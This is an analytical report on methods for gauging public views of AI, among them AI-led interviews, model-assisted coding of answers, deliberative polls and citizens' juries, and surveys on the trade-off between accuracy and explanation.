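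People's accounts of how they used AI didn't match Anthropic's usage data. In the interviews, 65% said they mainly worked together with AI, and 35% said they mainly had it do tasks for them. An analysis of conversations with Claude found a nearly even split, at 47% and 49% respectively. AI-led interviews, like human-led ones, rely on what people say they do, which may differ from what they actually do. But the two samples were different, so the gap doesn't prove that people misdescribed their habits.

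For the larger run, Anthropic invited Claude users to take part and received answers from 159 countries in 70 languages. The AI interviewer asked what people would have AI do if they could "wave a magic wand", then asked about their hopes, experiences and concerns. Many people began by talking about productivity. When the AI asked what that would make possible for them, some who had wanted help with emails said they wanted more time with their families. If they had been typing into a survey text box, they would probably have mentioned only the emails. The follow-up question may also have nudged people towards a more personal answer, since it invited them to look for a deeper hope.

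The most common concerns were unreliability (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human autonomy (22%). Nearly 12% worried that companies restrict AI too much, a concern that people who have never used a chatbot are unlikely to raise.

Interview percentages show how many people raised a concern, which isn't the same as how many share it. Among North American interviewees, 25% raised concerns about jobs and the economy. When Anthropic surveyed Americans at about the same time and showed them a list of possible harms, 64% were at least somewhat worried about job losses. Some of the gap comes from who took part, because 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it. But even 54% is more than twice 25%, so much of the difference probably comes from showing people a list.

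Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found the same limits in written answers. They analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries described how they would instruct an AI model to behave. People had one text box and wrote about 40 words each. 49% asked for truthfulness, and less than a quarter asked for any other single value. Only 2% asked for privacy, although Annenberg found that 69% of Americans expected AI to harm privacy.

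People who asked for truthfulness wanted different things. Some wanted the AI to cite experts, some to present every side, and some to say unpopular things. Most just used words like "factual" or "accurate", and because there was no follow-up, the researchers couldn't find out what they meant. An interviewer could have asked what the AI should do when experts disagree.

The answers also revealed disagreements that a single average would hide. Of the 15% who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. Some people attached conditions, for example that an AI should never sound human unless the user asks. A company that trains its model by having people choose between two replies would learn which reply they preferred, but not the conditions they attached to that preference.

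### Can a model code the answers?

Nobody can carefully read 80,508 interviews, so Anthropic used Claude to sort them into categories. To test this kind of coding, researchers have people code some of the same answers and measure how often they agree with the model. Some agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

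Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 answers asks for truthfulness, and each says yes to half of them. They would agree on 50 by chance. If they agree on 75, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had a second person code a tenth of the PRISM answers. Kappa was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between a person and the language model on the same sample, so the model agreed with a person about as well as another person did. The model's score may be slightly inflated, because the main coder had seen its results before doing her own full coding. Matching human agreement is also a modest achievement when two people agree only moderately. The two people seem to have understood some categories differently, such as one that combined helpfulness, friendship and love, and a better model wouldn't fix that.

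The model also applied categories more freely than the main coder, so its counts were higher. This distorts percentages more than random disagreement does, because errors in one direction don't cancel out, however many people are interviewed. Suppose a model finds 90% of the people who raise a worry but also wrongly flags 5% of those who don't. If 20% raise the worry, the model's figure will be 18% + 4% = 22%, which is close. If only 5% raise it, the model's figure will be 4.5% + 4.75% = 9.25%, nearly double the true one.

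Researchers can correct for it if they know both error rates:

true share = (reported share − wrongly flagged share)/(correctly found share − wrongly flagged share)

If 5% of transcripts mention a worry, and a model detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will report the worry in 9.25% of transcripts. Researchers who know both error rates can recover the true share by calculating (9.25% − 5%)/(90% − 5%) = 5%. To estimate the error rates, people have to code a random sample of transcripts without seeing the model's answers. The sample must be large enough to include rare worries, and researchers should check each major language separately.

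Wuttke and colleagues used a model to divide their transcripts into 16,034 segments and label them, then had two trained researchers check the labels. Agreement was 85% on the subject of a segment and 79% on the type of argument. These figures are encouraging, but the researchers were probably more likely to agree because they started from the same suggested labels.

Models seem less reliable when they also have to invent the categories. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale let a model build its own list of categories as it read the PRISM answers. The list began well, but as the model read more answers, the categories became too broad or repeated each other, and the model rarely corrected them. For now, people should probably write the categories.

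### Who agrees to be interviewed

Anthropic says its approach bridges the usual trade-off between depth and volume. It does allow more conversations than any team of interviewers could conduct. But the trade-off also involves representativeness, which these studies did not improve.

| Study | People | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Wuttke and colleagues | 571 | Two opt-in panels in Germany |
| Guven and colleagues | 41 | Students on a university campus |
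| Anthropic, first test | 1,250 | Crowdworking platforms |
| Anthropic, larger run | 80,508 | Claude users who accepted an invitation |
| Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (text box only) | 1,500 | English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries |

None of these is a probability sample, and Meng's warning about large samples of volunteers applies to conversations too. Researchers could invite a probability panel to AI-led interviews instead, but the sample would stop being random if nearly half dropped out, as in the German trial. Linking records better would prevent some of that loss. People who dislike typing or can't get a microphone to work are a harder problem, because they probably also have the least experience of AI.

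An AI interviewer may also put off people with the doubts about AI that researchers most want to hear. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used. People who distrust these companies may not want to confide in their products. The terms for recent sessions could make them more reluctant, since Anthropic may combine a person's answers with aggregated data on how they use Claude, and may share those answers with outside researchers or journalists.

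None of these studies measured how many AI sceptics declined to take part. In the German trial, 64 of the 1,103 people who started (6%) left after an introduction that said an AI would lead the conversation, before being assigned to a format. The share is small, but these people belonged to online panels, and the researchers don't know why they left. A better test would use a panel whose members have already given their views on AI in an ordinary survey. Researchers could invite a random half to talk to an AI and the other half to talk to a person, then compare who accepted.

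### When an AI asks about AI

People who do take part may answer differently because an AI is asking, for example by softening their criticism of AI. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its first test, in which 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction with the conversation at least five out of seven. The same tendency to be positive may have affected what they said about AI.

An AI interviewer could also make people more candid. Tirumala and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are more open about sensitive subjects with automated systems than with human interviewers. Using AI at work can be a sensitive subject. A fact-checker told Anthropic's interviewer that they had kept quiet when a colleague professed to hate AI, and that they told nobody how they worked. They might have been less frank with a human interviewer who seemed to share the colleague's opinion.

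These studies can't show which effect is stronger. Wuttke and colleagues asked about migration and Guven and colleagues about studying, while Anthropic had no human interviewers for comparison. An experiment similar to that of Guven and colleagues but with questions about AI would measure the effect directly. Using several companies' models would also help, because a single model's tendencies affect every interview it conducts.

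### Explaining technical options

An AI interviewer could, in principle, explain a technical choice more consistently than a team of human interviewers. Suppose researchers ask whether a council should let an AI system decide housing benefit claims. They could have the interviewer read out a fixed description, then answer questions from a list of checked facts about errors, costs and appeals. Everyone who asked whether claimants can appeal would get the same facts, and the transcript would record exactly what the interviewer told them.

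A prompt doesn't guarantee this. The systems in both experiments used settings that add some randomness to the model's wording, so two people could get different explanations of the same fact. If someone asks about something not on the list, the model may make up an answer, and the person has no reason to doubt it. A false figure in a survey's briefing misleads everyone in the same way and a reviewer can spot it beforehand, whereas an invented answer may appear in only one interview in fifty.

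None of these studies tested how well an AI interviewer explains a topic. The interviewers in Germany and Copenhagen asked people about their own views and experiences, so they didn't have to explain anything. Researchers could test this directly by giving one randomly assigned group a written briefing and another the same briefing plus an AI that answers questions, then asking both groups to apply what they had learned to a new case. Experts would also have to check a sample of the AI's answers for mistakes and one-sided wording. The AI might improve people's understanding and still push their opinions in one direction, so the researchers would need to compare the two groups' opinions as well as their scores.

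## Combining discussion with a representative sample

AI can interview thousands of people, but so far most of them have been volunteers. Researchers can also ease the trade-off by combining methods, using conversations to learn how people understand a question and a survey to measure how many hold each view.

### Starting with conversations or with a survey

Discussions held before a survey can supply its wording and options. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) developed policies for AI assistants this way. Members of the public discussed the subject online, software picked out points of agreement, and GPT-4 turned these into policy clauses. Experts and the public revised the draft before a final vote. People therefore voted on clauses that came from the discussions rather than from a researcher's list. But a search for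 agreement can leave out the points that divide people, and the final vote can't measure support for an option that was dropped earlier.

Taking part may also make people more favourable to a policy. Support rose each time Konya and colleagues asked people to judge a policy's clauses one by one, so someone who saw only the finished policy might like it less.

Researchers who run a survey first can use it to choose interviewees with contrasting views. In Quinnipiac's poll on medical scans, only 3% of Americans said they would rely on the AI alone. Thirty randomly chosen interviewees would include about one such person, but a survey of 1,000 people would include about 30. Researchers could then interview ten of them and ten people who wanted only a human.

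CaSE, which campaigns for science and engineering in Britain, used a short recruitment questionnaire to balance the focus groups in its 2025 research on public attitudes to research and development. Each of the eight groups included at least two centre-left voters, two Conservatives and two supporters of Reform UK, and no more than four people who were already interested in science. The researchers later re-interviewed ten of the 64 participants, partly to hear any further thoughts, and collected recorded video answers from another 12. They then noted where the discussions supported or challenged the survey findings. But a survey can only identify differences that its questions cover. If the important difference is between people who have been refused a loan by a computer and people who haven't, balancing the groups by party won't reveal it.

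### The RSA's survey and citizens' jury

Researchers can also run a survey and a discussion side by side and compare the results. The RSA, a British charity, did this in 2018 to study public views of automated decision systems, which make or inform decisions about people and may use AI. The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* (2019) describes both the survey and the discussion.

YouGov surveyed 2,074 British adults online in April. Only 32% knew that AI was used to make decisions, and fewer knew that it was used this way in the workplace (14%) or in criminal justice (9%). Sixty percent opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice.

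The citizens' jury had 25 to 29 members at different stages and met over four days between May and October. Jurors heard from 24 expert witnesses and answered the question "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" They broadly supported such systems in the National Health Service, which they trusted, and were open to letting a system decide on pay rises or promotions. They were more worried about facial recognition by the police, whom some jurors distrusted. Their conditions included unbiased training data, independent audits, a right to appeal and human involvement in significant decisions.

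The jury sounds more favourable than the public, but not necessarily because jurors learned about the technology. The survey asked whether people supported particular uses, while jurors were invited to set conditions. Someone could oppose automated recruitment as they imagine it but accept it with an appeal and an independent audit. The RSA also aimed for roughly equal numbers of jurors who were positive, negative and neutral about technology, so the jury may have been more favourable than the public from the start.

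The survey measured how widespread opposition was. The jury suggests what might reduce that opposition, but it is poor evidence of how many people would change their minds. One juror reported having "more questions and uncertainty because we learnt more", which a question about support or opposition would not have captured.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, paid for the jury. The RSA designed it independently, with an outside facilitator and an advisory group that helped choose the witnesses. The RSA also held two separate workshops with young men from ethnic minorities, because a small group's experiences can easily be overlooked in a jury that mirrors the population.

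### How a deliberative poll works

If the RSA had given a large random sample the same questionnaire before and after the discussions, it could have measured how opinions changed. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s for this purpose. It has seven parts:

1. Researchers recruit a random sample of the population.
2. Everyone answers a first questionnaire before seeing any information.
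3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks it for balance.
4. They discuss the proposals in small groups.
5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Discussions and panels usually alternate.
6. Participants answer the same questionnaire again.
7. A control group answers both questionnaires without reading the briefing or joining the discussions.

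Stanford University's online platform uses software instead of a human moderator. Groups of 5 to 12 people meet by video, and speakers wait in a queue for turns of up to 45 seconds, according to *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026). The software also nudges quiet people to speak.

The control group shows what would have happened anyway, because people's answers can change between two surveys even if they learn nothing. The effect of the event is

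(participants' change) − (controls' change)

Separating the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion takes more than two questionnaires. A 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors could separate them because it surveyed people before they received information, after they had studied it, and again after three days together. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested whether AI agents based on the first-round answers of 498 participants would respond like the real panel. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes of opinion, so simulated participants are not yet a substitute for real ones.

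### Deliberative polls on AI

Meta has paid for several deliberative polls on AI, which it calls Community Forums. In October 2023 it worked with Stanford on one about how AI chatbots should treat their users. Stanford has since run others, some with more sponsors.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | AI agents, which carry out tasks for users | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
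| October 2025 | Colorado's AI law | US, with a separate Colorado sample | 202 and 52 |
| November 2025 | AI agents | India, US | 503 |
| November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearables | India, US | About 550 |

The 2023 participants learned something, but less than one might expect from a weekend of study. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* on two questions that the briefing answered. The share of American participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose from 34% to 50%, and in Germany it rose from 40% to 60%. The share of American participants who could say what kind of data such systems learn from rose only from 20% to 24%.

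The forum on wearables showed the same pattern two years later. The share of its 319 American participants who could describe "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, but the share who knew what data language models use rose only from 12% to 13% (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). Deliberation seems to teach people definitions more easily than how the technology works. This matters most for technical options, because someone may know the right term and still misjudge an option's consequences.

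The 2023 forum changed some opinions. Chang and colleagues asked whether chatbots should use people's past conversations without telling them. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), American participants' average support fell by 0.96 points and the control group's fell by 0.37, so the forum lowered support by about 0.59 points.

Most opinions changed little relative to the control group. Of the 144 comparisons (36 proposals in each of four countries), 30 were statistically significant, while about seven would be expected by chance. Spain had 11 of the 30 significant results and the United States had four.

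Some of these effects came mainly from changes in the control group. In Germany, Chang and colleagues found an effect of +0.45 on support for letting people use a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person. Participants' support barely changed (−0.12), while the control group's fell by 0.57, so it would be misleading to say that discussion made Germans more favourable.

The significance tests may also overstate how certain the results are, because people who talk to each other can change their minds together. Goyal and colleagues studied 116 groups of American students discussing politics and the climate. In groups that voiced more support for a proposal, members moved further towards it, including those who said nothing about it. If 393 Americans stayed in groups of eight and ρ, the correlation between answers within a group, were 0.05, their answers would provide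 only as much information as about 291 independent ones. Reassigning people to new groups for each session, as Stanford's platform does, should reduce this problem.

Opposite changes in opinion can cancel out in an average, so Goyal and colleagues also checked whether participants changed order in how strongly they supported a proposal. Suppose one person supports a proposal more strongly than another. On a typical question in the 2023 forum, about 34% of such pairs had swapped order by the second questionnaire, compared with 31% in the control group. Deliberation changed the order of participants on nearly every question, but most of this change also happened without it, perhaps because many people's first answers weren't firm.

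"No opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants but only from 8.3% to 8.2% among controls, the clearest sign that deliberation helps people form opinions. In the wearables forum, opposition to glasses that automatically select what to record rose from 55% to 73%, while support fell only from 18% to 16%. Nearly all of the net change came from people who had been undecided or in the middle. An ordinary survey would have come close to the level of support found after deliberation but greatly underestimated opposition.

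Participants in the other forums were mostly willing to accept AI if they kept control. In the industry-wide forum on AI agents, they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to these if a person had to approve the final step. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the companies involved as Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll on rules for AI in work, healthcare and housing. The poll's Colorado sample of 52 would have a margin of error of about ±14 points even without weighting, so it is too small to settle a close question about the state's own law.

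### Who attends and who sets the agenda

Attending a weekend of discussion is a bigger commitment than filling in a questionnaire, and most people decline. In 2023, YouGov asked 16,344 members of its opt-in panels whether they would be interested in online discussions, and 34% said yes. Stanford then invited 3,974 of those who were interested, and 39% took part. If Stanford had invited all of them, about 13% of the original 16,344 would probably have attended.

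Chang and colleagues reply that they weighted the sample and that participants resembled the control group in age, sex, education and most opinions. They conclude that the results apply to each country's general population. That goes too far, because everyone in the control group had also said they were interested. The comparison can't show whether participants resembled the two-thirds who weren't. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, which seems high less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

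The comparison with the control group is also weaker because participants chose whether to attend after Stanford had assigned people to the two groups. In Germany, the groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event, when chance would produce about two such differences. Chang and colleagues point out that both groups were on the same side of each issue, but some of the later differences may still reflect who chose to attend.

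Using AI to run the discussion may put off some of the people researchers most want to hear from. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), an experiment with 1,850 Germans, found an "AI penalty", meaning people were less willing to join deliberations that used AI. Over 90% of the Americans who attended the wearables forum agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part, but 20% thought it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

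Participants also depend on whoever writes the briefing. Stanford has outsiders check it, who for the industry-wide forum included the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Collective Intelligence Project and academics from India. Experts with competing views then answer the groups' questions, which lets participants challenge the briefing.

These checks don't remove the problem of who chooses the options. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that participants in a deliberative poll choose from a restricted list drawn up beforehand. The wearables forum offered three ways for AI glasses to decide what to record. People could reject all three, but none described glasses that don't record at all. Meta, which sells AI glasses, co-organised that forum. Letting people help write the proposals, as Konya and colleagues did, and then putting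 them to a deliberative poll would partly address this problem.

In all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, the share of people who said that AI had a positive impact on their lives was 1 to 12 percentage points higher after the event than before. Briefings that favour the sponsors could explain the rise. It could also come from people trying chatbots for the first time, since the share of Americans who had used one rose from 60% before the 2023 event to 71% after it. Comparing briefings by different authors would help to separate these explanations.

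### Whether opinions last and sponsors act

Stanford says the forums aim to give companies "durable steers". A questionnaire at the end of the event can't show that opinions will last, because participants have just heard the arguments and may forget them. In the Dutch survey on electricity, the least educated respondents' choices were hardly more consistent than chance two months later. A third questionnaire after six months, for both participants and controls, would be a much better test.

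It is also hard to tell what sponsors do with the results. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, says Meta publishes them so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them too. BIT, the consultancy that helped run the 2023 forum, says the forums produce "concrete and actionable recommendations", but this does not show that anyone has acted on them. Meta promises to report from time to time on how each forum affects its decisions, but its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, last updated in March 2026, lists the findings without naming any change to a product.

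OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec after a survey are easier to check because the company published the disagreements and its response. A sponsor could go further by committing in advance to answer each recommendation by a set date and explain any rejections. The RSA warns that ignoring the results could damage public trust.

### Dividing a budget

Suppose researchers have £30,000 to study a new option, such as letting an AI system decide housing benefit claims. How they should divide the money depends on whether they mainly want to find misunderstandings or to estimate support in different subgroups. The example rests on these assumptions:

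- **Prices:** An interview costs £300, a focus group of eight costs £1,500 and a completed survey costs £15, including staff time. These figures are illustrative.
- **Misunderstandings:** One person in 20 has a particular misunderstanding. It always comes up if that person is interviewed, but only half the time in a group and never in a survey whose writers don't already know about it.
- **Subgroups:** The survey compares four subgroups of equal size, and weighting doubles the variance. This is realistic, since Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* gives margins of ±6.0 and ±6.3 points for two 2026 surveys of 500 Colorado adults, compared with ±4.4 for an unweighted random sample.

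| Main purpose | Interviews | Groups | Completed surveys | Chance of finding the misunderstanding | Margin of error in each subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 99% | No estimate |
| Groups only | 0 | 20 | 0 | 98% | No estimate |
| Find misunderstandings | 50 | 2 | 800 | 95% | ±9.8 points |
| Estimate support | 10 | 0 | 1,800 | 40% | ±6.5 points |
| Survey only | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0% | ±6.2 points |

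For finding misunderstandings, the design in the third row is a better use of the money than 100 interviews. It lowers the chance of finding this one only from 99% to 95% and leaves £12,000 for a survey. If the interviews come first, the survey can include a comprehension check to estimate how common the misunderstanding is, with a margin of error of about ±2 points if the true share is 5%. The two focus groups add little to the chance of finding it, but they show whether people correct one another or spread the mistake.

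Estimating support in subgroups requires far more completed surveys. A gap between two subgroups must reach about 14 points to be statistically significant with 800 surveys, but only about 9 points with 1,800. Ten interviews beforehand are still worthwhile, because they widen the margin of error in each subgroup by only 0.3 points and have an 89% chance of revealing a misunderstanding shared by one person in five, which could distort the results far more.

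Under these assumptions, a group of eight reveals about as many misunderstandings as four interviews, so a group is better value for finding them only if it costs less than £1,200, the price of four interviews.

A large deliberative poll would not fit this budget. The RSA paid each juror £175 for the first weekend. At that rate, paying 400 people would cost £70,000, not including the cost of writing a briefing or recruiting a control group.

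## One question asked in different ways: accuracy or explanation

Researchers have used two citizens' juries, two rounds of a national survey and several online experiments to ask the public whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that makes them less accurate. The jurors mostly chose accuracy for medical decisions, while the researchers who ran the survey concluded that the British public puts explanation first. The experiments produced both results, depending on how researchers asked the question.

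Systems that learn complicated patterns from data may reach decisions that even their engineers can't explain, but they often make fewer mistakes than systems that follow simple rules. A simple system sometimes predicts just as well, but these studies asked people to suppose that there is a trade-off between accuracy and explanation.

### Two citizens' juries

The two juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each met for five days in February 2019. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, commissioned them together with a health research centre at the University of Manchester. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) says the two organisations considered surveys and focus groups less useful because the subject was complex and needed long discussion.

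*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers advertised for jurors mainly on a job website and received 451 applications. They chose 36 people, 18 for each jury, to resemble England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the range of opinion in the RSA's 2018 survey. Before selection, 64% of the jurors were uncomfortable with the idea of fully automating more decisions, the same share as in that survey. Each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses.

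For the first two days, jurors heard from four experts. One explained the trade-off, one covered the law, one argued for accuracy and one argued for explanation. Over the next two days, the jurors considered four situations:

- The National Health Service (NHS) uses AI to diagnose strokes.
- The NHS uses AI to match donated kidneys with patients.
- A company uses AI to shortlist job applicants.
- A police force uses AI to choose which offenders can join a rehabilitation programme instead of being prosecuted.

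In each situation, the jurors chose between three systems. System A followed rules that people had written, so anyone could trace how it reached a decision from start to finish. System B combined many decision trees and was about as accurate as a human expert. People could find out which factors mattered, but not how they mattered. System C used deep learning and gave no explanation. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted.

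| System | Accuracy | Explanation | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | Full | 0% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| B | 85% | Partial | 14% | 6% | 56% | 36% |
| C | 95% | None | 86% | 92% | 25% | 22% |

Switching from System A to System C would cut wrong decisions from 25 in 100 to 5 in 100. The organisers picked these figures to make the choices clear, and real systems may differ much less.

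### The jurors' reasons

In the medical situations, jurors thought an accurate decision would save lives and waste fewer kidneys. They saw little use for an explanation of a stroke diagnosis, since doctors don't normally give one and patients seldom ask. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where people care about having won and not about the order of the balls. The few who chose System B for strokes or kidneys hoped some explanation would help patients avoid another stroke or improve their chances of a transplant.

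Accuracy seemed less important in recruitment because jurors doubted that there was one best person for a job. They wanted rejected applicants to learn what to improve. They also worried that a system trained on past hiring decisions would repeat old biases, which people could spot more easily with an explanation. Other jurors thought AI might correct the biases of human recruiters.

Jurors argued most passionately about criminal justice. Some doubted that AI could judge whether a person would reoffend, and one thought accuracy mattered less because the data were "so subjective anyway". An explanation could start a conversation between the police and the offender and show the offender what to work on in rehabilitation. Those who preferred System C cited its lower risk to the public.

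These reasons suggest that jurors cared about what someone could do with an explanation. A patient can't change the results of a brain scan, but a job applicant can take a course or rewrite a CV. The seriousness of the decision explains the votes less well, because prosecution is serious too.

### What 36 votes can establish

If the 36 jurors were a random sample, the 31 votes for System C in the stroke situation would give a population estimate of 86%. The usual margin of error is ±11 points, but that formula works poorly when a sample is small and nearly everyone agrees. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable in such cases, is 71% to 94%. System C got eight votes in the criminal justice situation, which gives a Wilson interval of 12% to 38%.

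Even these wide ranges understate the uncertainty, because the jurors came from a pool of people who had seen an advertisement, wanted to take part and could spare five days. They also talked to each other, so their votes weren't independent. In the recruitment situation, the Manchester jurors split evenly, with six votes for each system, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose System B. Both juries had the same witnesses, materials and facilitators. If everyone had voted independently, a gap that large in support for System B would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. It was the only large gap across the four situations, so it could still be chance, but one persuasive juror could also have caused it.

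If ρ, the correlation between votes within a jury, were 0.1, the formula for people in groups implies that the 36 votes would contain only as much information as about 13 independent ones. The range for the stroke vote would then widen to about 60% to 96%. Whatever its width, the range describes informed opinion, so it can't be used to estimate what the public thinks now.

The contrast between the situations is stronger evidence than any single percentage. The same 36 people voted in all four, so differences between jurors can't explain why support for System C fell from 92% to 22%.

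Differences in the evidence might explain some of it. For the medical situations, jurors saw interviews with a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from the Stroke Association. For the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be assessed by them. A rejected job applicant might have argued more strongly for explanations, or an applicant wrongly rejected by a less accurate system might have argued for accuracy over explanations.

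ICO and The Alan Turing Institute also acknowledge that the materials may have overemphasised accuracy and left out how easily some AI systems fail in unfamiliar conditions. The questions may have led jurors to imagine themselves among the majority who get a correct decision. Some industry experts wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined getting a wrong diagnosis.

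### The British survey

In November and December 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute surveyed 4,010 adults in Great Britain from a panel recruited by random sampling. They told respondents that many AI systems are meant to make decisions faster and more accurately than a human can, but that it may not always be possible to explain a system's decision to a person. They then asked, "Which statement do you feel best reflects your personal opinion?" The table lists the options, two of them slightly reworded.

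| Option | Share |
|---|---|
| Making the most accurate AI decision is more important than providing an explanation | 10% |
| An explanation should be given in some circumstances, even if that makes the AI decision less accurate | 26% |
| An explanation should always be given, even if that makes all AI decisions less accurate | 22% |
| Humans, not computers, should always make the decisions, and should be able to explain them to those affected | 31% |
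| Don't know or prefer not to say | About 11% |

The researchers concluded that the public values explainability more than accuracy. That conclusion depends on how one reads the options. Random error is a smaller concern, since the margin of error for the largest group is about ±1.4 points before weighting.

A juror who wanted System C for strokes and System A for criminal justice would have to choose the second option, that an explanation should be given in some circumstances. The researchers count this answer as support for explanation, but it equally supports accuracy in all the other circumstances, and only the third option puts explanation first everywhere.

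The most popular option avoids the trade-off, because someone who wants humans to decide hasn't said which AI system they would choose if there had to be one. The option also combines two demands, that a human should decide and that the human should be able to explain the decision, so some of the 31% may care about only one of them.

Excluding this group and those who gave no opinion leaves the 58% of the sample who chose an answer about AI systems. Of these, 17% put accuracy first, 45% wanted explanations in some circumstances and 38% always wanted them. So about six in ten of the people who accepted the choice would put accuracy first at least some of the time. This makes the conclusion that the public prefers explanations much less secure, though it doesn't show that the public prefers accuracy.

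The survey report's introduction also cites the juries as finding that people prioritise explainability over accuracy. That roughly fits the criminal justice vote, but in both medical situations the jurors prioritised accuracy over explainability.

### The same question two years later

The Ada Lovelace Institute repeated the question in late 2024, in the UK survey it published in 2025. Only 8% put accuracy first, and 37% said humans should make the decisions. Those who wanted humans to decide and those who wanted AI systems always to give an explanation together made up 62% of the sample, compared with 53% in 2022.

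The researchers describe the results as consistent with the earlier round. The overall pattern is similar, but the share who wanted humans to decide rose from 31% to 37%, more than chance alone would usually produce with samples of this size. The rise might reflect growing concern about AI, but it might also come from the change of panel or from adding Northern Ireland, so it's weak evidence of a trend. NatCen, which carried out the second survey, gives that survey's figure as 31% in an online summary, but this appears to be the 2022 figure.

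Other answers from the same survey fit the jurors' distinction between medicine and other uses. When people could tick as many concerns as they liked, 41% worried about unclear decisions in AI that assesses cancer risk, compared with 54% for AI that assesses loan applicants or welfare claims. But for cancer risk, only 23% worried that the AI would be less accurate than a doctor. People could tick both concerns, so these figures don't show whether they would choose accuracy or explanation if they had to give one up.

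### Seven experiments

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, tested how having to give something up changes people's answers about AI explanations. By "interpretability" they mean how well people can understand why an AI system decides as it does, though they used the words "explainable" and "understandable" with participants. They analysed answers from 2,475 people across seven online experiments. The first five asked only how important explanations were, and the last two made people trade them off against accuracy.

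| Experiment | Date | Country | People recruited | People analysed | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | April 2019 | US | 200 | 170 | Rate the importance of explanation for 20 uses of AI |
| 1B | January 2021 | US | 293 | 258 | Rate the importance of understanding AI's decisions |
| 1C | January 2021 | UK | 298 | 246 | Same as 1B |
| 2 | October 2019 | US | 120 | 84 | Rate explanation with different stakes and scarcity |
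| 3A | May 2021 | US | 302 | 261 | Rate explanation for systems that are 60% to 90% accurate |
| 3B | November 2019 | US | 120 | 112 | Choose between explanation and accuracy |
| 3C | August 2021 | US | 1,501 | 1,344 | Same as 3B, but with one level of stakes and scarcity per person |

In the first five experiments, people consistently valued explanations. On a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important), the average rating was 3.70 in the American replication and 3.68 in the British one. In the first experiment, reviewing parole had a median rating of 5, while organising pictures had a median of 2. Whether the AI made the decision itself or only advised a human made no significant difference.

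The second experiment varied stakes and scarcity separately. For example, an AI system might allocate vaccines against a mild or a deadly flu, with plenty of doses or very few. Explanations seemed more important to participants when the stakes were high and when there wasn't enough for everyone. Their ratings barely changed with the system's accuracy. Even for systems that were right 90% of the time, participants on average rated explanations as more than moderately important.

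The last two experiments used a slider that ran from an AI system that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" to one with the opposite qualities. On average, people moved the slider towards accuracy. They moved it further when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, even though explanations seemed most important under those conditions.

People preferred accuracy, but only moderately. In the largest experiment, the average response was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so people were far from unanimous. Stakes and scarcity had tiny additional effects in that experiment, where each person saw only one combination of the two. The effects were larger when people compared several versions of the same situation, which drew attention to the differences.

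Comprehension checks tested whether people knew what "explainable" meant and, in the later experiments, whether they understood their task. In the two trade-off experiments, people also had to show that they understood "accurate" and the slider. Excluding anyone who failed twice removed 36 of the 120 people in the second experiment but only 127 of 1,501 in the last. The checks make it more likely that people knew what they were choosing. But they mostly tested recall of definitions, and nobody had to work out how many patients or applicants would get a wrong decision.

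The participants came from two opt-in platforms. Four of the samples matched the national population on age, sex and ethnicity, but not on education. In the largest, 63% had at least a four-year degree. The results are therefore good evidence that the form of the question changes the answer, but weaker evidence of how many Americans prefer accuracy.

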